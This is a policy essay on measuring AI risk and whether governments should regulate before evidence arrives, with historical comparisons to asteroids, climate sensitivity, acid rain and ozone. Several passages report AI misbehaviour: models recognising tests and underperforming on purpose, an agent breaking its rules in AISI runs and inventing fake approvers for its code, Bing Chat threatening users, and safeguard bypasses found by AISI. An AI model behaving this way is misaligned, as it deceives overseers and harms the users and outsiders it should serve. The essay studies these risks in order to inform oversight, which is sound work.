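In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, AI raised the average donation by about 21p and professional fundraisers by about 7p.

These effects had mostly faded by September 2026, when the researchers contacted the participants again. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. When the study first came out in June, it included the immediate effects but not these follow-up results.

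A lasting shift of two points could still matter in a close election if AI reached enough voters, and repeated conversations might add to it. The study can't show how likely either is. Its participants were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes talking to a stranger, and few voters would do that for a campaign. AISI has also looked for political harm more directly, and estimates that 13% of eligible UK voters used chatbots to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In a separate experiment, people who used AI to learn about political issues ended up about as well informed as those who searched the internet, although AISI acknowledges that other studies have found otherwise.

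Researchers can't ethically measure the harm from biological weapons, so they measure how much AI helps novices with safe substitutes. AISI found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan, compared with people who had only the internet, though someone would still have to carry out the plan by hand. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the AI group would have.

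Private funders paid for the largest test of whether AI helps novices do the kind of lab work involved in making a virus. Grants for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, as well as from Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had in mid-2025. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

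Subject experts and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. The results were more reassuring than these forecasts, but so few people succeeded that the trial couldn't rule out a useful amount of help from AI. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. Pooling all five suggests that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. A very large effect from those models is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

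Los Alamos National Laboratory, which belongs to the US government, ran a similar but smaller study. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a three-day task. Three of the five who had ChatGPT finished it on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still appear about a quarter of the time. The researchers concluded that a good test should be so hard that almost nobody can finish it without AI, so that any help from AI shows up clearly. But a test can also be too hard to show whether AI helps, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, where hardly anyone finished even with AI.

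AISI says that novices in its laboratory studies can succeed at hard tasks with AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link in the one task where they checked. Even if the link is real, it could mean that persistent people both ask more questions and get better results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still calls the laboratory evidence mixed and describes hands-on skill as a significant barrier for non-experts. More published studies would therefore help, and AISI has said it aims to publish more of this work.

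By the autumn of 2026, the AI group's results described models more than a year old. The internet group's results will stay useful longer, because new models don't change how many novices succeed without AI. The trial also complicates the case for public funding, because the industry helped pay for research on a rare disaster. But a government could repeat the trial with current models, which no company is required to do.

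Safeguards also affect whether a dangerous ability leads to harm. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a way round the safeguards of every system it has tested. But between two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to get answers to requests about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. AISI found hardly any relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and attributes the differences in resistance mostly to how much effort the developer had made. This is one of the more useful findings for a regulator, because it means that more capable models won't automatically be better protected.

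Research has reduced uncertainty least about how much harm AI will cause. It has measured several of the steps that lead to harm, but nobody can yet combine those measurements to estimate how many elections AI will swing or how many attacks it will make possible.

### Obstacles to good measurement

A model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than afterwards. The AI Security Institute (AISI) searched more than 2,700 transcripts for deliberate underperformance and found no model whose written reasoning revealed that intention. The search could catch only models that wrote down what they were doing. In a few cases, models noticed the test and acted differently. AISI has also tried two methods of detecting deliberate underperformance from models' internal activity. Both worked well on small models but became less accurate when a larger model did a more complicated task.

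This failure is worse than ordinary test error. If the most dangerous systems are also the best at recognising tests, testers could catch a smaller share of dangerous systems as the danger grows, while the results still look reassuring.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise another problem, which would exist even if every model behaved honestly. They argue that the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles real professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the US bar exam, but that is very little evidence of whether it could practise law, where tasks such as preparing a filing have no single right answer. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they propose building the application and watching professionals use it in realistic conditions.

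Realistic studies are slow, however. The biology trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. AISI can run its automated tests within days of getting a model, but these tests resemble real work least. A government could shorten the delay by keeping a laboratory, approved procedures and a pool of volunteers ready, and running the same trial on each new generation of models. That would cost far more than another set of exam questions, and private donors are hard to find for such dull, repeated work.

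Harder tests are also expensive to build, because finding out whether a task takes an expert 40 hours means paying an expert to do it, preferably several times. AISI has timed experts on only a little over a third of its narrower cyber tasks, and has few timings for the six longest. The Government Office for Science expects the problem to get worse, because more capable AI is harder to evaluate.

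### How experts pool the findings

Governments also pay experts to review the separate studies together. The best-known result is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and an advisory panel with members from more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on it. The report reviews published research and describes where experts disagree, but it makes no policy recommendations and does not combine the evidence into a probability of catastrophe.

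Much of the 2026 edition concerns what is still unknown. It describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. It also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. For most risks, it finds little systematic data on how often harm occurs or how severe it is, and it says it is unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. According to the report, progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue or accelerate sharply.

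Annual summaries go out of date quickly in this field. The 2026 edition appeared before the biology trial, AISI's completed cyber ranges, the persuasion study and the tests of unsanctioned actions. Bengio's team had already issued two shorter updates in late 2025 because a yearly report was too slow.

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Their task is to review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and to produce a yearly report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it. The panel gives countries without their own testing institute a source of information that doesn't belong to Britain, the United States or China.

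Neither group tests models itself, so both depend on what others publish. They could not use the results that AISI shared only with ministers and companies in its first two years in a public summary. If governments want pooled assessments to narrow disagreement between countries, publishing more of the results they have already paid for would be an inexpensive first step.

### Can research reduce deep uncertainty?

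Research has turned deep uncertainty into something close to ordinary risk for a particular model in a particular test. Before the summer of 2026, nobody could have given a grounded probability that an agent would break its rules in AISI's scenario. The agent has since done so in 10 of 122 runs, and anyone can use that count to estimate the probability, much as an insurer uses crash records. To this extent, Narayanan and Kapoor are right, and the Government Office for Science is wrong that more data cannot help.

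The Office's view of the future is closer to the truth. An insurer's records stay useful because next year's drivers will be much like this year's, but next year's AI models will differ from this year's in important ways. AISI's two doubling estimates failed for this reason, and would have failed even with a larger sample of old models. But the Office did not follow its own principle strictly. For the 2026 set, it rewrote the evidence behind its scenarios and dropped the scenario in which AI fell short of expectations.

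Research has also identified new risks. Few officials would have planned for an AI agent that invents people to approve its code. This discovery should count as a success even if it doesn't bring experts' forecasts closer together, because a software company can now require proof of identity from anyone who approves a change.

These studies are most useful for decisions officials and companies must make within a few months, such as whether to delay a particular model's release or which network weaknesses to repair first. None of them comes close to establishing whether AI will lead to catastrophe, and no test of a current model could establish that.

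## Has public research settled uncertainty of this kind before?

Governments have paid for research on uncertain dangers before, with very uneven results. Astronomers have largely settled whether a big asteroid will hit the Earth this century. Climate scientists took four decades to halve their uncertainty about how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet. A ten-year American programme on acid rain produced some good science, but its final report came too late for the law Congress had wanted it to inform.

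### Looking for asteroids

*Twenty years of planetary defense* (2018) describes how astronomers heard on 11 March 1998 that a newly discovered asteroid almost a kilometre wide might hit the Earth in 2028. That year Congress ordered NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 1 km across within ten years. An impact of that size could cause a global catastrophe, and nobody knew where most of the objects were.

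Telescopes photograph the sky repeatedly, software picks out whatever has moved, and astronomers calculate where each object will go over the next century. Accidental rediscoveries also help them estimate how many objects they have missed. If 85 of every 100 objects a telescope picks up are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is probably about 85% complete, after a correction for objects that are unusually hard to see.

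The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a review by scientists who advise the US government, reported that astronomers had found nearly 85% of an estimated 940 large objects. None of those found threatened the Earth within a century. Objects this big hit about once in 700,000 years, so before the search the chance of an impact in any given century was about 1 in 7,000. With 85% of the objects ruled out, it was about 1 in 47,000. ECN (2011) reported that NASA had passed its target, with 93% found. Around 2009, NASA was spending only about $4 million a year on the search.

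The survey helped astronomers learn whether an asteroid was likely to hit Earth, though it didn't change any asteroid's path. The National Research Council compares it to looking both ways before crossing a street. If astronomers had found an asteroid on a collision course, governments would probably have had decades to deflect it.

Better observations can also make a danger look worse before they rule it out. In December 2004, astronomers calculated that Apophis, an asteroid almost 300 metres wide, had a real chance of hitting the Earth in 2029, but later observations showed it would miss. Early observations leave a wide band of possible paths. If the band is 100 times as wide as the Earth and includes the Earth, the chance of a hit is about 1%. If new observations narrow the band to 40 Earth-widths and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 2.5%. The chance falls to zero only when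 the band no longer includes the Earth.

Progress on smaller asteroids has been much slower. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020, but provided no money for the search. An object of this size hits about once in 30,000 years and could devastate a region. Astronomers had found only 40% of them by January 2019 (Dreier, 2019, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*). Large budget increases came too late to meet the deadline.

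Some objects may stay hidden however much governments spend. Ground telescopes struggle to see anything that approaches from the Sun's direction, and astronomers might have only months of warning before a comet arrives from the outer solar system. It is also uncertain how much damage an object of a given size would do. In 1908 an object exploded over Siberia and flattened at least 2,000 square kilometres of forest. Researchers had estimated that this happens about once in 2,000 years, but newer simulations suggest that a smaller and more common kind of object could have done it, in which case it happens once every few hundred years.

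Baum's *In order to prepare for the impact of AI* uses the asteroid search as a precedent. He puts the odds of a large impact at about 1 in 5,000 per century, and says the odds of an AI catastrophe could be as high as 1 in 100 or even 1 in 10. He suggests that if Congress would pay to study the smaller danger, it should take the larger one seriously. The comparison is a fair argument for spending money on AI risk, but it doesn't show that the money would produce a similar answer, and no physical record supports his odds for AI.

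### Forty years on one number

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the Earth's average temperature if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put it between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. The panel used two early climate models and judged how far the processes missing from them might shift the answer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, gave the same range in 2013. By then its assessments had drawn on more than a hundred papers, according to the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes' *Temperature and CO2 briefing note*.

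A simplified equation explains some of the difficulty. Once the climate has settled,

warming = *F* / *λ*

Here *F* is the extra heat that the added carbon dioxide traps, about 4 watts per square metre for a doubling. The feedback factor *λ* is how much more heat the planet sheds for each degree it warms. Lowering *λ* from 1.33 to 1.00 raises the warming from 3°C to 4°C, but lowering it by the same amount from 2.67 to 2.33 adds only about 0.2°C. A small uncertainty about feedbacks can therefore leave a large uncertainty about how high warming could go. Clouds cause much of this uncertainty because they both reflect sunlight and trap heat.

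The range finally narrowed in 2020, when a group led by climate scientist Steven Sherwood combined three kinds of evidence: how clouds and other processes work, how much the planet has warmed since the nineteenth century, and how the climate behaved in the distant past. For each possible sensitivity, they estimated how likely all the evidence would be if that value were true. Weak evidence can add up this way. If three independent lines of evidence each make 1.5°C a third as likely as 3°C, together they make it one twenty-seventh as likely.

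*Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?* (Sherwood and Forest, 2024) attributes the narrower range to both new evidence and the new method. The IPCC could not have done this itself in its previous reports, because it reviews research and may not carry out its own. In 2021 it adopted a likely range of 2.5°C to 4.0°C, half as wide as Charney's. The extremes are still possible; the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes reports that the 2020 study left a 1-in-20 chance of more than 4.9°C.

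Nic Lewis, an independent researcher, disputes the new range. In 2022 he used much the same method and got a lower, narrower one. Sherwood and Forest say his result comes from using the evidence selectively. Sherwood is defending his own study, but he and Forest also concede that the choice of starting assumptions can move the ends of the range as much as leaving out a whole line of evidence.

Progress over those four decades was uneven. The IPCC raised the bottom of its range to 2°C in 2007, then lowered it back to 1.5°C in 2013, partly because studies of recent warming were giving low values. Scientists now think many of those studies were misleading, because clouds will probably respond differently in the future than they have so far. Climate models' estimates of sensitivity also spread further apart just as other evidence was narrowing the range. Individual studies often gave ranges that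 were too narrow, because each team assumed its own method was sound. Some teams used essentially the same evidence and got ranges that barely overlapped.

Governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, all before the range of climate sensitivity estimates narrowed. Every value in Charney's range already gave them a reason to cut emissions. Warming the world by 3°C takes a doubling of carbon dioxide if sensitivity is 3°C per doubling, and a quadrupling if it is 1.5°C. A low sensitivity would therefore give governments more time but would not make endless growth in emissions safe. A better estimate was more useful for deciding how fast to cut emissions than for deciding whether to start. It is also less useful once countries aim for net zero, because future warming then depends more on other factors, such as how much sunlight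 air pollution blocks.

### Ten years of acid rain research

Congress set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) in 1980 and gave it ten years. Sulphur dioxide from power stations in the Midwest seemed to be acidifying lakes hundreds of miles away, and Congress wanted to know how bad the damage was and what to do about it. Annual spending rose from $17 million in 1982 to about $85 million in 1987, according to *Acid Rain* (1987), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Estimates of the total range from $500 million to $570 million.

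The programme planned to publish assessments in 1985, 1987 and 1989 so that Congress could use the results as they came in. A new research director, J. Laurence Kulp, arrived in 1985 and had the first assessment extensively rewritten. It came out in 1987, and its summary called the problem small and exaggerated.

In *A View of NAPAP from North of the Border*, Schindler (1992) explains how that summary made the damage look small. The summary counted a lake as damaged only if its pH had fallen below 5, although earlier studies had found harm beginning just below 6. (Each one-point drop in pH means a tenfold increase in acidity.) Schindler, a Canadian ecologist, had helped acidify an experimental lake from pH 6.5 to 5.05, and it lost about a third of its species. The programme's rule would have counted that lake as undamaged. Kulp resigned, and a representative of the programme retracted the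 summary before Congress.

The final report, more than 6,000 pages long, used the threshold of 6. The programme's scientists concluded that acid rain had caused 75% of the acidic streams and 47% of the acidic lakes in the eastern United States, and that lakes would recover fairly quickly if sulphur emissions fell. Reason's *No Pap* (1990) points out that only 4% of the sampled lakes were acidic and that the researchers found no evidence of harm to crops. Schindler objects that the programme largely ignored Canada, where American pollution had helped acidify many more lakes.

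People still disagree about how much the research influenced the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which required deep cuts in sulphur dioxide. The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* calls the law the programme's legacy. Pielke and Betsill's *Policy for science for policy* (1997) concludes that the final assessment came too late for the debate and that the programme affected the law only indirectly. It quotes a congressional staffer who called the assessment "totally irrelevant".

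Timing was one problem, but Congress also lacked a comparison of its options. Its members could have known the main findings, which Reason published in June 1990, five months before the president signed the law. But the programme had cut back its economic research after 1985, and according to its oversight board it spent less than 10% of its budget on turning findings into advice. Kulp, the programme's former director, was warning that the bills before Congress would cost tens of billions of dollars, and better economic work might have shown whether he was right.

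The programme proved more useful after the law passed. It kept monitoring the results and later found that emissions had fallen by far more than the law required, at a fraction of the predicted cost (White House, *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health*). The economist Milton Russell, who chaired the oversight board, called the programme "a long-term scientific success and a short-term policy disappointment" (Russell, in *NAPAP*).

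### How the ozone law forced a decision

Pielke and Betsill contrast acid rain with the ozone layer, where American research did lead to action. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that blocks harmful sunlight. Congress paid for research, and in 1977 it also specified when the findings would require regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to regulate any substance that it could "reasonably" expect to damage the ozone layer and endanger health.

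In 1980 the EPA said that CFCs were dangerous and proposed further limits, but the Reagan administration did not act on the proposal. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences study made the threat look smaller, which helped members of Congress who wanted to repeal the EPA's legal duty to act. They failed, and in 1984 an environmental group sued the EPA for not meeting that duty. As part of the settlement, the agency agreed to support an international convention on ozone. In May 1985, British scientists reported a 40% loss of ozone over Antarctica.

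If Congress had repealed the duty in 1982, it would have relied on an estimate that soon looked far too reassuring. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues later called this "negative learning", in which new research moves experts away from the truth for a while. A government that funds research should expect some negative learning and should be slow to drop a safeguard because of a single reassuring study.

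The legal duty was not the only reason for success. CFCs had only a few large producers, and those companies developed substitutes.

### Does AI meet the same conditions?

| Case | Did the danger stay the same during the research? | What could scientists measure? | Were the results in time? | Who could act on them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroids | Yes | Objects found, and objects still missing | Yes, nothing was due to hit | NASA and other space agencies |
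| Climate sensitivity | Yes | Warming per doubling of carbon dioxide | Too late for the first treaties, which did not need them | National governments |
| Acid rain | Mostly | Acidity, with a disputed threshold for damage | The findings were, the analysis of options was not | Congress |
| Ozone | Mostly | Ozone loss | Yes | The EPA, which had a legal duty |

AI differs most from these cases in the first column. An asteroid found in 1998 still follows a predictable path, and climate sensitivity is the same quantity today as when it was measured in 1979. But researchers who spend two years studying an AI model may finish after its developer has withdrawn it.

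Unlike asteroids, AI developers also respond to the findings. This is often good, because a company that learns how a public institute got round a safeguard can fix the weakness. The published result then goes out of date because the research worked. But a company can also train its next model to pass the test without removing the danger. Volkswagen did something like this with diesel cars, whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers exposed this by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. AI testers similarly need to monitor models in real use and keep some tests secret.

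Public funders could put more of their money into studying things that change slowly, such as how long hospitals take to fix a known software flaw or how well DNA suppliers check their customers. These will matter whichever company has the best model next year, so a careful study of either could stay useful for years.

Measuring AI risk is more like measuring acid rain than tracking asteroids. Testers can measure a lot, but someone has to decide which scores count as dangerous, and that choice can determine the headline finding, as the pH threshold did for acid rain. Publishing the scores as well as the verdict would at least let others apply a different threshold.

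AI researchers also lack a good estimate of what they have missed, and they could borrow the astronomers' method for making one. Suppose two teams search the same model separately for ways round its safeguards. One finds 30, the other finds 20, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found a third of the weaknesses on the first team's list, which suggests that it catches about a third of all the weaknesses. Its 20 therefore imply a total of about 60, of which the two teams have found 40. The true total is probably higher, because some weaknesses are hard for everyone to find, like asteroids near the Sun. A regulator would still learn more from a rough lower estimate than from a list of the problems found so far.

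Timing is easier to get right, at least for narrow questions that automated tests can answer within days. Larger studies could avoid NAPAP's mistake if funders first asked which decision was coming and when, then set aside money to compare the options. An interim answer before the vote would help legislators more than a 6,000-page report delivered afterward.

The weakest point at present is enforcement. Britain's AI Security Institute can test a model but can't stop a company from releasing it, and the White House accord is voluntary. The EU has enforcement powers, but most leading developers are American or Chinese. As the ozone law suggests, a legislature could decide in advance what finding would oblige a regulator to act, and let outsiders sue if it doesn't. Frontier AI, like CFCs, has only a few large producers, but it has no obvious substitute, so companies would fight such a law much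 harder. It would therefore probably be easier to pass before any particular model had triggered it.

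## Should governments wait for the evidence before they regulate?

In the ozone case, Congress decided in advance how much evidence would require a regulator to act. Governments have rarely done this for AI, so they face what the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls an "evidence dilemma". Early rules may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If governments wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, and a sudden leap in AI's abilities could make protection impossible.

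*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a rule that may become outdated. Some governments impose duties only on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve models by letting them use more computing power while they work out an answer, so a model below the limit may now be as capable as one above it. Waiting also carries a risk, because the best systems improve from month to month and a major law usually takes years. If a government starts to legislate only after it has proof, those years are added to the time it spent waiting for the evidence.

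Bengio and colleagues make no recommendation about whether governments should wait for evidence before they regulate AI. Other people's recommendations range from waiting for demonstrated harm to stopping frontier development.

### Evidence first

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of frontier models. He wanted policy to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand what dangers AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes all three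 to argue against them, but warns readers not to treat people who hold such views as a single camp.

There are good reasons to wait for the evidence. A rule against a danger that never arrives still costs money, and companies that have adapted to it may defend it because it keeps smaller rivals out. Legislators also learn from a documented harm what kind of rule they need. A law drafted in 2022 would probably have covered fake images at length and barely addressed AI agents that break into other companies' systems.

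Someone has to look for evidence of harm, and AI companies hold much of it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues point out that Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on its cause. Companies even have a reason not to look for dangers, because lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side in a lawsuit.

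A record without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those flights made engineers more willing to ignore warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because even if each launch had a more than one-in-four chance of failing, nine in a row would still succeed about one time in 20.

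Casper and colleagues are most worried about how industries have used the demand for proof. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print both statements and a passage from Lofgren's letter without names, and ask readers to guess who said what.

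The resemblance is uncomfortable, but it doesn't show that Lofgren was wrong. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, so the tobacco companies were asking for evidence that existed. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. The tobacco case does show that asking for more proof is an easy way to delay a rule, and that legislators can't tell from the request alone whether the person making it is sincere. They could find out by asking whether that person would support a law to collect the missing evidence.

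### Rules that produce evidence

An evidence-seeking policy is a rule whose main purpose is to produce information. Stanford HAI's *Top scholars call for evidence based approach to AI policy* introduces a 2025 *Science* article in which Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue for such policies. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require large developers to disclose more about their safety practices, and monitor harms once a model is in use. They also want legal protection for outside researchers, who often have to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards to study misuse. Doing so usually breaks the developer's terms of service and could lead to a ban or a lawsuit.

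Support for evidence-seeking policies is unusually broad. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend them in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, although they doubt most of the catastrophic scenarios. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what AI researchers around the world agree on, asks policymakers to require reporting that generates evidence. California moved in the same direction after Newsom's veto. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) started from the evidence dilemma, and three months later Newsom signed a law that relies mainly on disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

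Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to hurry with process regulation, which produces the missing knowledge. Mistakes in process regulation also do much less harm. If a government sets the wrong computing threshold for a register of models, for example, some companies fill in forms unnecessarily.

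They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures and incident reporting. By their count, the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part as of February 2025. The UK, Canada and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a national AI institute.

Bommasani and 16 colleagues had published an earlier version of their argument in 2024. Casper and colleagues criticised it sharply, finding its four milestones too vague to act on and reporting that five of the 17 had ties to AI businesses that the 2024 article didn't disclose. The *Science* article answers the complaint about vagueness fairly well, since a legislator could draft a bill from its recommendations.

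Developers object that the paperwork would be a burden and that the information collected could be used to justify tougher rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies already promise to do much of this, and that the information would lead to tougher rules only if people found it convincing. Their reply is reasonable, provided the duties apply only to large developers.

A more serious objection, from people who expect the worst, is that an incident report comes too late to help if the harm is irreversible. Legislators also have to define in advance what counts as an incident. California's law covers cases where loss of control of a model causes death or injury, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. It might not cover an agent that broke into another company without hurting anyone.

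### Acting before anyone knows the odds

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), law professor Tokson argues that a government may restrict a technology even when nobody can reliably quantify the danger. He points out that governments already act without reliable numbers on pandemics, climate change and genetic modification. When a new technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, he recommends the maximin rule, which selects the policy with the best worst case. He supported California's SB 1047 as a small step in the right direction.

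As evidence that the risk is nontrivial, he says that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. That was an exaggeration when he wrote it. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave such an answer, depending on the wording of the question. The claim is closer to the truth now that the median estimate has risen to 10%.

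Tokson also rejects the claim that history offers no guide to the risk. He would break the path to extinction into steps, such as the arrival of superhuman AI, its misalignment and the displacement of a weaker species by a stronger one. Each step has precedents, from chess programs to invasive animals, and an analyst can estimate the probability of each separately and multiply them. The multiplication is valid, but it doesn't narrow the disagreement. If informed people's estimates for each of three steps range from 10% to 90%, the product can range from 0.1% to 73%.

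The maximin rule also goes further than Tokson does. In the worked example with four policies, it would choose the moratorium on new frontier models, because the moratorium's worst payoff is −10 and licensing's is −20. Yet the moratorium was the worst of the four policies in both of the milder futures. Once a government decides that the risk is more than trivial, the rule requires it to ignore those results, however unlikely the bad future is. Deciding which risks are trivial still requires a judgment about probability.

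Regulating early could also do harm if the forecasts behind it are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think the biggest dangers from ordinary AI come from people who use it to gain power or money at others' expense. Strict licensing would leave powerful AI in fewer hands and so make those dangers worse. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish this. They compare it to the risk from YR4, an asteroid that in early 2025 seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further observations resolved the question.

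Tokson could answer that astronomers knew the date of the possible impact and had seven years to make observations. No one knows the date for AI, so a government can't be sure that the evidence will come before the harm. This is a good argument for precautions that are easy to reverse, but a weaker one for a licensing system that might entrench two or three companies for decades.

### Stopping first

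The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants to halt frontier AI development worldwide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by its technical governance team, argues that companies may soon build AI far more capable than people without understanding how it works or having a reliable way to control it, and that extinction is the likely result. The team wants the halt to last until researchers have justified confidence that they can continue safely, which it says might take decades.

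The same MIRI document lists about 400 questions for other people to research. MIRI objects only to studying the danger while companies keep increasing it, because the answers may arrive after companies have built a system that makes them irrelevant.

The team admits that a halt is not currently politically feasible. It therefore asks governments to first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI work if they ever decide to. Much of this would involve tracking the specialised chips that developers need. People who don't expect extinction might still want such a switch, because it would also help against terrorists or a hostile state.

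Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone could enforce restrictions like these. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and better methods and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost. If the computing power needed for a dangerous model halved every year, then after a ten-year halt inspectors would have to find projects about a thousandth of the original size. A halt that also banned research into better methods would slow this decline, but inspectors would find it much harder to detect that research than to count chips.

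MIRI's team rates the danger of war and of losing control of AI as low under a halt, and much higher on most other paths. Those ratings depend on the major powers keeping to the agreement. If one of them cheated, the others might have given up their lead for nothing. A halt would also delay whatever medicines and economic growth AI would have brought, which the team lists as a drawback. Building the means to halt AI development without using it avoids most of these problems. The main risk is that whoever controls it gains a great deal of power over everybody else's technology.

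### Agreeing in advance what would trigger action

Signposts offer a middle course between acting now and waiting for events, provided that somebody has already promised to act on them. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which Bengio co-wrote, called for AI companies to make "if-then" commitments that tie safety measures to dangerous capabilities, with outside scrutiny of the details. It also recommended that governments meanwhile prepare powers to halt development. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 describing how they plan to manage such risks.

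*Taking control* (2023) objects that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. Development continues until auditors have clear evidence that a model is already dangerous, whereas in other hazardous industries the company has to show that its product is safe. No one enforces a voluntary promise, either. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that companies mostly apply their triggers before they release a model to the public. It recommends testing models for scheming and the ability to evade control before the company's own staff start using them.

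The burden of proof largely determines what a trigger does. For example, a hypothetical law bars developers from connecting a new frontier agent to the internet, even for internal use, if the agent attacks outsiders' computers in more than 1% of test runs. A public institute gives the agent ordinary tasks in 300 runs on a simulated network that contains decoy companies, and counts the runs in which the agent attacks one.

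If the developer has to prove with the usual 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, the agent must get through all 300 runs without an attack. If the regulator has to prove that the rate is above 1%, there must be at least seven attacks. The table shows the chance that an agent would be allowed online under each rule.

| True rate of attacks | Developer must prove safety | Regulator must prove danger |
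|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 97% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 61% |
| 5% | Almost 0% | 0.7% |

An agent at twice the legal limit would usually pass if the regulator had to prove it unsafe, while an agent at a tenth of the limit would fail about a quarter of the time if the developer had to prove it safe. More testing would reduce both errors. With 3,000 runs, the burden of proof would change the result only when the agent attacked in roughly 0.7% to 1.3% of them.

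The law also has to specify who acts. Here, once the developer received the result, it would have to keep the agent offline, and the regulator could fine the developer for failing to. If ministers had to approve each restriction, a company could lobby them over each model.

If the developer disputes the result, perhaps because the decoys were unrealistic, the law could keep the agent offline for two weeks while a second institute repeats the test with scenarios that neither side has seen. Both institutes could publish their counts. If the second institute missed the deadline, the restriction would lapse unless the developer had obstructed the test. Losing two weeks would hurt a company in a race, but an agent that attacks a stranger's computer can do its damage in an afternoon.

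These tests would not catch an agent that recognised the decoys and behaved well around them. So the law also needs a trigger that doesn't depend on tests. It would require an agent to be taken offline after one confirmed attack on a real outside system, whatever its test score.

### Did the events of 2026 change policy?

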